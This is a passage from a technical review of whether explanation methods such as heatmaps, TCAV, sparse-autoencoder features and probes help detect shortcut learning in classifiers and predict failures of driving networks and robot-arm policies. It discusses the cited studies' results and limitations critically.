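The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. They told a random group in advance that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

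| Explanation | Not warned, normal classifier | Not warned, reliant classifier | Warned, normal classifier | Warned, reliant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the classifier that relied on a spurious signal only when they had been warned to look for one and saw TCAV scores. TCAV may have had an advantage because it labels each concept in words, so participants who had been warned could read the signal's name on the chart.

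Adebayo and colleagues think the results cast doubt on all three types of explanation, which may be slightly too harsh. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the reliant classifier one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw no explanations gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, but not reject the classifier. That could help a team that responds to hesitation with more tests. However, the ratings do not show whether participants knew what to test, and medians on a five-point scale are crude. For instance, people who had been warned but saw no explanation preferred the reliant classifier.

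### A signal that a person cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. The paper first criticises the similarity measures, using a toy test with two made-up heatmap methods, one ideal and one that produced pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure barely distinguished them.

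Their alternative is to train a detector, a second model that receives an explanation and decides whether it came from a reliant or a normal classifier. If the detector is no better than guessing, the explanations probably contain no usable information about the shortcut. The idea comes from information theory. The detector's average loss, in bits, is

loss = 1 − *D*<sub>JS</sub> + *e*,

where *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations and *e* is the extra loss from the detector's own imperfections. If the two sets are identical, *D*<sub>JS</sub> is 0 and even a perfect detector loses a full bit, as with a coin toss. If they never overlap, *D*<sub>JS</sub> is 1 and a perfect detector loses nothing. Real detectors were too imperfect for the loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers report the detector's accuracy instead.

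For each planted signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal classifiers. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The pictures came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

| Pictures and signal | Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | Influential training examples | Extracted concepts |
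|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The detector was right at least 98% of the time when it was given only heatmaps of 3dshapes pictures that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class it accompanied in training. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use.

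A small calculation shows how this is possible. In a hypothetical set of 64 × 64 pixel heatmaps, reliance on a shortcut raises every pixel's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone judging from a single pixel whether a classifier relies on the shortcut would be right 52% of the time. A detector that averages all 4,096 pixels would be right more than 99.9% of the time if the pixels varied independently. Real pixels are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. A person would see a map that is very slightly brighter all over, with no region that stands out.

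The detector also had a great advantage over a person, because it learned from 140 classifiers and the researchers already knew which ones had a shortcut. An engineer normally has one classifier and doesn't know whether it has one. To build a detector, a team would have to plant a shortcut in many classifiers, so it would need some idea of what kind to plant. Cardozo and colleagues tested detectors on the same signals they had learned from, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on stripes would detect a square, let alone a mat. Even if a detector correctly flagged a classifier, the engineer would still have to find out what was wrong with it.

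### Looking outside the object

It may be easier to describe what a classifier should use than to list everything it should not. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, ask the user only to draw a box around the object. Vision transformers are networks that cut a picture into patches, called tokens, and process them as a sequence. The model in their example divides a picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers remove one patch at a time and measure how far the confidence in the correct class drops:

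Δ<sub>k</sub> = *ŷ* − *ŷ*<sub>−k</sub>,

where *ŷ* is the confidence for the whole picture and *ŷ*<sub>−k</sub> is the confidence without patch *k*. A transformer can process a sequence of any length, so there is no need to fill the gap with grey or black, which could itself affect the output.

They then compute two ratios. The first divides the average drop for patches outside the box by the average drop for patches inside it, and the second does the same with the largest drops. For example, if removing a single patch lowers the confidence by at most 0.15 outside the box and at most 0.05 inside it, the second ratio is 3. A value above 1 suggests a shortcut. In experiments on ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found classes in which several models relied strongly on the surroundings for many pictures. Common sources of this reliance included watermarks and background artefacts.

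This could in principle expose a shortcut that nobody had suspected, but the mats would be difficult because each covers dozens of patches, and removing any one of them might change almost nothing. Removing all the patches outside the box at once would be a better test for a shortcut of this kind. A box also can't expose a shortcut inside it, such as a scratch on the gripper. The surroundings are sometimes relevant too, because a wall next to an object can spoil a grasp.

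### Correcting a shortcut and what the user must know

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a classifier that has learned a shortcut, three of which use explanation methods. Four of the five require knowing what the shortcut is, or at least which pictures contain it.

| Method | What it does | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group | Labels for the shortcut |
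| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss | Labels for the shortcut |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's activations | Labels for the shortcut |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction | Labels for the shortcut |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered pictures to the training data | An expert who checks the altered pictures |

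A group here is a combination of class and shortcut, such as "secure grasp on a grey mat". The researchers used five image datasets: synthetic squares, two sets of celebrity faces, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles under a microscope. They made two versions of each of the first four, with 1,000 pictures per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of pictures, which left eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each rare group. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly, so only one group was rare. They didn't change the proportions of the follicle pictures, in which size naturally correlates with the stage of growth.

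The uncorrected classifier for the symmetric squares was right on 97.5% of the validation pictures. On new pictures, its average accuracy over the four groups was 51.1%, and its accuracy in the worst group was 1.8%. The next table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, for six of the nine versions when the researchers supplied correct labels for the shortcut.

| Dataset (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
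|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tissue, symmetric (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, asymmetric (hospital's colour cast) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
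| Follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, although it achieved nothing on the asymmetric tissue samples. It is also the only one of the five that works without labels for the shortcut. The method alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's output, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. In one example, the program changed the output from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark bolder, leaving the mouth as it was. The expert would say that the person is still not smiling, and the altered picture would join the training data with that label.

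An engineer could treat the mats in the same way. If the altered picture shows the same firm grip on a grey mat and the classifier now predicts "slips", the engineer only has to recognise that the grip has not changed. They would see the change of mat in the picture even if they had never thought about mats before.

Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with another classifier, trained on data without the shortcut. A team that doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such classifier, so people would have to check the altered pictures. With four altered pictures per original, a set of 1,000 originals would require 4,000 judgements. The method also needs a generator that can alter the pictures convincingly.

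### Shortcuts found by accident

For the other four methods, Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the missing labels with SpRAy, the clustering method that had found the copyright tag on horse pictures. They got usable labels for five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they plotted the heatmap data in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand, trying many settings. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares. For the symmetric smiling set, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For blond hair, they got no usable labels. They doubt that someone who didn't know what the shortcut was, or whether there was one, could have reproduced their results.

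Two of SpRAy's failures are the clearest cases in the study of an explanation method drawing attention to a possible shortcut that nobody had suspected. On the tissue samples, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of some images. By chance, all the pictures with the bar were in one class. On the blond-hair set, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of by gender. The researchers had planted neither pattern and were looking for something else.

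The bar and the background remain only possible shortcuts because Delzer and Bender did not investigate them further. The classifiers may not have depended on either. Pasting the black bar onto pictures of the other class would have been a quick test. The examples also show that searching for a known shortcut can be the wrong way to use SpRAy, because a group that looks like a distraction from that search may be the one worth testing.

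### Explaining an error and foreseeing one

Most of these studies asked people to judge a classifier or to say how it works, and in the husky test the students could see both errors. An engineer investigating a robot's failed grasp has a similar advantage. The engineer knows which picture, object and time were involved, and can ask what was different about them. Before deployment, the engineer has to imagine a picture that nobody has taken and predict the classifier's output for it.

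Explanations that help people understand a model may not help them predict its output or spot its mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures. They also describe a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to spot the mistakes of a linear model of house prices even though they could see its coefficients. An unfaithful explanation can't have caused that difficulty, because a linear model's coefficients specify exactly how it computes its predictions.

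One could test foresight with the mats by showing engineers heatmaps for ordinary, correctly classified grasps and asking them to write down the conditions in which the classifier will fail. A second group would see the same pictures without heatmaps. Comparing how many of each group's predictions prove correct on the warehouse pictures would measure what the explanations add. Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants this task. The closest result is probably the newsgroup experiment, where people correctly predicted which of two classifiers would do better on new material but did not predict which pages it would get wrong.

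## Do signals taken from explanations predict failures?

Cardozo and colleagues showed that a trained detector can find patterns in heatmaps that people can't see. Other researchers have built similar programs for cars and robot arms. These programs score how likely a failure is, using either an explanation of a network's current output or features from inside the network.

Researchers could claim that such a score warns during a run that the robot is about to fail, ranks models or working conditions before deployment so that engineers know which ones to avoid, or identifies the cause of a failure. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others. For example, a score that rises whenever a gripper hovers too long could give good warnings without showing which warehouses will cause hovering, or why.

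Most of the evidence concerns warnings during a run and comes from networks that output steering angles or arm movements rather than classes. A classifier already supplies a probability with each output, which engineers can use directly as a warning score, but a steering network outputs only an angle, so researchers have to construct a confidence score for it.

### Steering errors and attribution maps

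Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network to predict the errors of PilotNet, which takes a picture from a car's front camera and outputs a steering-wheel angle. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 pictures and computed attribution maps with VisualBackProp, a method designed for PilotNet. The other network, which had the same design, learned to predict the steering error from the map alone. An accurate PilotNet would have made too few errors to learn from, so they used a weakly trained one to produce the maps.

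The researchers counted an error of five degrees as unsafe. For comparison, they trained another error predictor on the camera pictures.

| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe errors detected from maps | Unsafe errors detected from camera pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped a lot in gentle turns but not at all in the sharpest ones. However, the paper gives no false-alarm rates, and a predictor that warned constantly would detect every error. PilotNet was also worst at intersections and sharp turns, perhaps because it had no navigation data to indicate which way the driver would go. A predictor could therefore detect many errors just by recognising an intersection.

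For a given network, the map is computed from the picture, so it can't contain any information about the error that the picture lacks. It can only make the information in the picture easier to learn, and this advantage might shrink with more training data. Mohseni and colleagues called their results preliminary and left rain and fog to future work. Their method also needs recorded errors to learn from.

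### ThirdEye and its rivals

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built *ThirdEye*, a tool that does not require recorded errors. It gives a high score to attribution maps that are uncommon in ordinary driving, on the assumption that uncommon maps accompany unexpected conditions. One version averages the map's pixel values, and another measures how badly an autoencoder trained on ordinary maps reconstructs a new one. Stocco and colleagues report that, in simulation, ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead and outperformed an existing failure predictor.

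Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ThirdEye with three scores that involve no explanation:

- SelfOracle measures image novelty. It trains an autoencoder on ordinary camera pictures, and a large reconstruction error means that a picture is unfamiliar.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one steering network many times with random neurons switched off, and measures how much the angle varies.
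- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights. The score is the amount by which their angles disagree.

The steering network, DAVE-2, came from the same NVIDIA research as PilotNet and had been trained only on sunny weather in a driving simulator. A failure meant that the car left the road. The test set contained 265 failures from three sources: 21 laps in extreme conditions such as snow at night, 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, and sunny laps driven by deliberately defective networks.

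None of the four scores needs data from failed runs. The researchers fitted a distribution to each score during ordinary sunny driving and set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms they would accept there. They then checked whether an alarm came one, two or three seconds before each failure. To summarise the results they used the F3 score,

F3 = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*),

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. It gives recall more weight than F1 does, because a missed failure costs more than a false alarm. The table shows averages over the three warning times, in per cent, with each predictor at its best threshold.

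| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F3, extreme weather | F3, milder weather | F3, defective networks | F3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

ThirdEye detected most of the failures, but about three in four of its alarms were false, compared with about one in five for the ensemble of five. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the paper describes the false alarms as coming from sunny laps in one passage and from abnormal conditions in another. ThirdEye's recall of 88% also can't be compared directly with the original 98%. Stocco and colleagues used a fixed window of 15 frames, whereas Grewal and colleagues adjusted the window to each recording's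 frame rate, which changed the results for ThirdEye and SelfOracle.

ThirdEye had one clear advantage over SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar images. When a defective network drove in fine weather, ThirdEye scored 84 and SelfOracle scored 57. SelfOracle had little to detect because the images were mostly familiar. ThirdEye uses attribution maps, which depend on the network as well as the image. This result is the best argument in the comparison for examining the network's workings, although the ensembles did better without any explanations.

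The ensembles may have predicted failures without measuring anything about the defective networks. The failures came from existing recordings, and Grewal and colleagues had to train new, sound networks for the ensembles. The score therefore seems to have measured how much sound networks disagreed about pictures recorded while a defective network was driving. They may have disagreed simply because the car was close to the edge of the road.

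ThirdEye also took 105 times as long as the ensembles, because it computes a map for every picture. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor. If the comparison is with that ensemble, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per picture. A car at 30 mph travels 3.5 metres in that time.

Confidence scores can help with classifiers too. Grewal and colleagues cite a study by Weiss and Tonella in which monitors based on these scores improved accuracy on four classification datasets. An explanation-based warning for a robot's classifier would have to do better than these scores to be worth using.

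### A plain probe on a robot arm's policy

Recent work on robot arms has mostly used OpenVLA, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements, so it is a policy, not a classifier. Researchers often test it on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a book in a rack or placing two moka pots on a stove.

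Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a linear probe could detect an approaching failure from OpenVLA's internal activations. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. They trained three logistic regression probes, each on a different layer, to distinguish the steps just before a failure from much earlier steps. On failed attempts with the rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. They also tested a confidence score based on how much the arm's movements varied under small random shifts to the image. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance.

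The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new attempts. The training and test attempts shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren describe the result as separating the steps in retrospect, not as prediction. Some steps labelled as warnings may also come after the arm is already stuck. One type of failure is 25 steps with almost no progress towards the target, and the warning period is the 15 steps before the logged failure. If the log records the end of the 25 steps, the whole warning period falls within them.

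The researchers also tested the probe, without retraining, on jittered camera images, a shift it had not been fitted to. Its AUROC fell to 0.689. They tried altered colours as well, but these caused no failures for the probe to predict.

On clean images, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some warnings were inevitable because the researchers set the threshold at a level that 5% of clean steps exceed. Others may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of its 100 attempts. But a robot that stopped for every warning would stop about three times per attempt.

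Mahato and Ren say that their probe doesn't locate a mechanism of failure. It may respond to poor image quality or to how far the task has progressed. They also did not compare it with a monitor that uses only the camera images. The probe explains nothing, but it is a useful baseline, because an explanation-based monitor should do at least as well or offer some other benefit.

### Features linked to success and failure

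In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite OpenVLA's activations as 2,048 features, of which 64 are active at a time. They ran the policy 50 times on each of ten LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They then used logistic regression to predict whether each attempt succeeded from the average activity of the features over the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the same method on raw activations.

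A failure prediction is of little use once the attempt can no longer be saved. To find when that happens, the researchers restored saved simulator states from the failed attempts and let the policy continue four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the features (95% interval 0.62–0.79) and 0.65 for the raw activations (0.57–0.74). The intervals overlap heavily, and only 25 failures were suitable for this test.

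| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Much of this performance could come from recognising the task. The success rate was 80% for the book and only 12% for the two moka pots. Given the published success rates for all ten tasks, a score based only on the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70. The features reached 0.68 during the first 80 steps. They came from the first layer of the language model, averaged over the parts that represent the image, so they probably contain much information about which objects are on the table. The paper doesn't report how well the features predict outcomes within a single task, and it includes no image-novelty or confidence score.

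Rogers and colleagues also looked for single features linked to success or failure. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 attempts in which it was most active. Four features had only one success each. For three of these, all 30 attempts came from the task with two moka pots, where about 26 of 30 attempts would fail anyway. The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. In the moka-pot task, it became active when the gripper reached a pot and stalled.

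To describe each feature in words, the researchers found the moments when its activity rose most and had a vision-language model describe what the arm was doing. They then gave only this description to a judge, also a vision-language model, which predicted how active the feature was in new clips. The mean AUROC over 12 feature-task pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the judge received another feature's description.

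The six pairs for features linked to success had an average AUROC of 0.90, and the six for features linked to failure averaged 0.62. One description, of a can being carried to a basket, scored a perfect 1.00. Another, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Some accurate descriptions were not specific to their feature. The description of a book being placed in its compartment scored 0.97, but another feature's description scored 0.92 on the same clips. With about 24 clips per pair, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.2, and Rogers and colleagues treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses. They did not alter the features to see whether the robot's behaviour changed.

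### Detection and diagnosis with MIND

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues did make such changes in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). Their method, MIND, starts with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state of the task, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". MIND gives a sparse-autoencoder feature a concept's name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The name must then pass the same test on attempts that weren't used to choose it.

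To check whether the policy uses a named feature, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the policy controlled a simulated arm. With OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect. With another policy, π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way. Amplifying the feature named for movement along +*x* reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. So a feature can reliably predict a movement even though amplifying it moves the arm in the other direction, and an engineer who relied on the feature's name to correct the robot would make the error worse.

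The monitor records how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. It combines these numbers *z*<sub>j</sub> into a weighted sum, so the difference between the current score *s* and the average score *s̄* in successful attempts splits exactly into

*s* − *s̄* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub> ( *z*<sub>j</sub> − *z̄*<sub>j</sub> ),

where *z̄*<sub>j</sub> is the average in successful attempts. Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has been active in 90% of recent frames instead of the usual 30%. It adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been active in none of the frames instead of the usual 50%, it adds 1.5. Together they suggest that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. The split is a faithful account of the monitor's score, but the policy may have failed for a reason that the score doesn't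 capture.

Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one that uses all the raw activations.

| Policy and task | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (opening frames) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (opening frames) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
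| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The named features detect failures about as well as the raw activations, so using readable inputs seems to weaken detection only slightly. The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 6% for π0.5 in simulation, but with 88 successful attempts this is a difference of about two false alarms. It doesn't compare MIND with an image-novelty or confidence score. The OpenVLA tests included new starting positions and an unseen task from each collection, but no new kind of visual disturbance. Both monitors also learned from failed attempts.

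Most alarms came after the failure had begun, with a median delay of 10 steps for π0.5 in simulation and 17 to 28 steps for OpenVLA. An alarm at that stage detects a failure rather than predicting it, though it may still let the robot stop or try again. With LingBot-VLA, the monitors received only the opening frames, and their AUROCs were much lower. Most of the pot-lifting failures happened after those frames, once both arms had grasped the pot.

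The real arm made few attempts (11 failures and 8 successes on the stove task), and the 95% intervals for both monitors in the table include chance. One variant of the monitor reached 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of the 11 failures, with one false alarm. The researchers had specified this variant in advance along with several others, so picking the best one afterwards makes the result look better than it is. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to the recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

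MIND did worst at naming the cause of a failure. A language model writes a short diagnosis from the record of active concepts, and 85% to 89% of its answers about OpenVLA attempts agreed with that record. But it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16. On the real stove task, the language model was right in 3 of 8 cases. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the list of concepts doesn't cover the stages of a task that distinguish types of failure. With the hand X-rays, TCAV likewise missed shortcuts that were not on its list.

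### From warnings to foresight

A successful warning shows that the network's activations, or the pictures themselves, contain information about the coming failure, which engineers can investigate before release. If feature 480 becomes active whenever the gripper stalls at an object, they might add demonstrations of recovering from a stalled grasp. They would still need to check that the stall causes the failure rather than being a symptom of it. They may also learn little new, since a 12% success rate already identifies the moka pots as a problem.

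But a monitor computes its score only once the robot is in the situation. Three seconds' notice may be enough to stop a car, but engineers can't use it to predict months earlier which roads will cause failures. To rank conditions in advance, they have to compute the score for situations the robot hasn't encountered yet. Majumdar and colleagues did this with edited photographs, using raw activations instead of explanations.

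In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and colleagues (2025) present Foresee, a tool that searches collision-free simulated drives for near misses, using a risk score based on the vehicles' positions, speeds and turning rates. It then reruns the seconds around each near miss with the other vehicle's model or steering changed. This exposed 38% more failures than choosing the moments by SelfOracle's image-novelty score, and 129% more than choosing them at random. A risk score can therefore help engineers find failures before deployment. An explanation-based score could be used in the same way, but none of the studies above reports trying this or tests whether such a score ranks new conditions correctly.

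Failures caused by shortcuts would be especially hard for these monitors to detect. In the mat example, the classifier relies on the mat in every picture. When it wrongly rejects a secure grasp on a grey mat, its attribution map highlights the mat as usual, so a score for uncommon maps would stay low. Image novelty would probably stay low too, because the training pictures contain thousands of grey mats and thousands of secure grasps. The members of an ensemble trained on the same pictures would probably learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. A monitor trained on failures could learn to detect such failures, but only if someone had already recorded secure grasps on grey mats and noticed that the classifier got them wrong.

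## How is a suspected failure tested before the robot is deployed?

A monitor would probably miss the errors on grey mats, but an engineer who suspects the mats can test that suspicion in an afternoon. The suspicion may come from an attribution map, a cluster of errors, an automated search for failures or experience. The engineer first has to turn it into a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

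### From an explanation to a prediction

Suppose an attribution map highlights the background in many pictures of grasps, suggesting that the classifier uses the background. To test this explanation, engineers need to specify a feature, a change to that feature, the output they expect after the change, and a result that would refute the explanation. Without these details, almost any result would fit it.

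In the mat example, the suspected feature is colour. The engineer photographs 50 secure grasps on the blue mat, slides a grey mat underneath without moving the gripper or the camera, and photographs them again. If the classifier relies on mat colour, its output should change from "holds" to "slips" in nearly every pair. If it changes in only two or three pairs, the explanation is wrong. Twenty changes would suggest that the mat is one cue among several. The engineer should write these thresholds down before taking the pictures, because it is easy to reinterpret a vague prediction afterwards.

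*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs of the method find the same mechanism and the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the training data. It is predictive if it states what the model will do under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

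The paper is mainly about language models. In one example, a model translating a sentence about a doctor into Spanish has to choose a gender and chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading implies that the model is biased, and researchers can't tell from the training data which reading is correct. The two readings differ only in what they predict for other sentences.

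The blue mat lay on one bench and the grey mat on another, and the benches may also have had different lighting. If a map highlights the background, the classifier could be relying on the mat's colour or on the lighting. Swapping the mats between the benches distinguishes these explanations, because they predict different outputs for a secure grasp.

| What the classifier relies on | Grey mat on the bench that had the blue one | Blue mat on the bench that had the grey one |
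|---|---|---|
| Mat colour | "slips" | "holds" |
| Lighting of the bench | "holds" | "slips" |
| The grip itself | "holds" | "holds" |

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. They consider sparse autoencoders not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. They rate probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each part of its input, meet none of the standards in their view. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and may be too harsh on attention maps. A map makes no prediction itself, but an engineer can add one, as with the mats, and the resulting claim is as falsifiable as any other.

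### An audit of classifiers that diagnose failures

Engineers can also test a classifier for shortcuts without first explaining it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* does this with classifiers that diagnose why a robot arm has failed. For real failures the cause is often uncertain, so the researchers caused failures on purpose in a simulator. A scripted program, which succeeded at least 95% of the time in undisturbed scenes, picked up objects and put them down while the researchers interfered in one of three ways:

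- To cause grasp failures, they weakened the grip, made the object heavier or made its surface more slippery.
- To cause detection failures, they hid the object, removed it, dimmed the lights or used a name for the object that the robot did not know.
- To cause placement failures, they closed the container, filled it to at least 70% or moved it out of reach.

The researchers collected 2,200 failures of each kind, varying the table's appearance, the lighting and the camera angle, and recorded each setting. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the cause from either camera images or force data (readings from the wrist and gripper). A classifier's score counted only if it passed three checks.

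The shuffle check retrains the classifier with the cause labels randomly reassigned. Its accuracy must fall to chance, since a higher score would mean that the classifier can get the label through some side channel. The transfer check tests the classifier on camera angles and scene appearances that were absent from training. The separation check requires training and test examples to come from different simulation runs, so that near-duplicates can't appear in both.

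For the transfer check, the researchers set a limit on how far accuracy may drop. If *b* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common cause, *s* the ordinary test score and *t* the score under new conditions, the classifier fails when

(*s* − *t*) / (*s* − *b*) > 0.25.

In other words, it may lose at most a quarter of its margin over chance.

| Classifier | Chance (*b*) | Ordinary test (*s*) | Worst transfer result (*t*) | Share of margin lost |
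|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement, from images | 0.397 | 0.998 | 0.605, new camera angles | 65% |
| Detection, from images | 0.315 | 0.910 | 0.813, new camera angles | 16% |
| Grasp, from force data | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.950, milder or more severe faults | 6% |
| Grasp, from two images | 0.347 | 0.442 | 0.345, new camera angles | All of it |

The placement classifier had the highest ordinary score but failed clearly. Its accuracy dropped to 0.605, below the rule's limit of about 0.85. The researchers think the classifier learned where the container appears in the picture because one of the three causes moves the container, and that position also changes when the camera moves. The detection classifier lost less than a fifth of its margin from the same kind of change.

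The way the researchers caused the failures also helps the force-data classifier. They argue that its score still counts because it uses the mechanical effects of a weak grip or a heavy object, measured by sensors that a real robot has. Its accuracy did not change when they restricted it to the force and gripper readings. When they compared only faults of similar size, it still separated the causes with an accuracy of 0.97, so it was not just measuring how severe the fault was.

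The placement classifier passed the shuffle check because reassigning the causes also breaks their connection with the container's position. It also passed the transfer check for new scene appearances, with a score of 0.926. Only the new camera angles exposed the problem, so a team that didn't test new angles would have approved a classifier with a near-perfect score.

The 25% limit is a convention, and the paper doesn't apply it consistently. It describes four of five image classifiers for grasp failures as passing all checks, but its figures show that two of them lost 36% and 58% of their margins from new camera angles. The two that pass have ordinary scores of 0.531 and 0.545, so the conclusion that images reveal little about these failures still holds.

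The researchers found the placement shortcut by varying the camera angle, which required no attribution maps or knowledge of the classifier's internals. An explanation might still have helped them work out what the classifier had learned. The container's position can reveal that someone moved it out of reach, but it probably can't distinguish a closed container from a full one, so the classifier must have used something else as well. The researchers tried to remove the shortcut by normalising the contrast of the images, but accuracy from new camera angles rose only to 0.683, and accuracy on new scene appearances fell to 0.881. A direct test would be to move the container slightly, still within the robot's reach, and check whether the classifier now identifies its position as the cause of failure.

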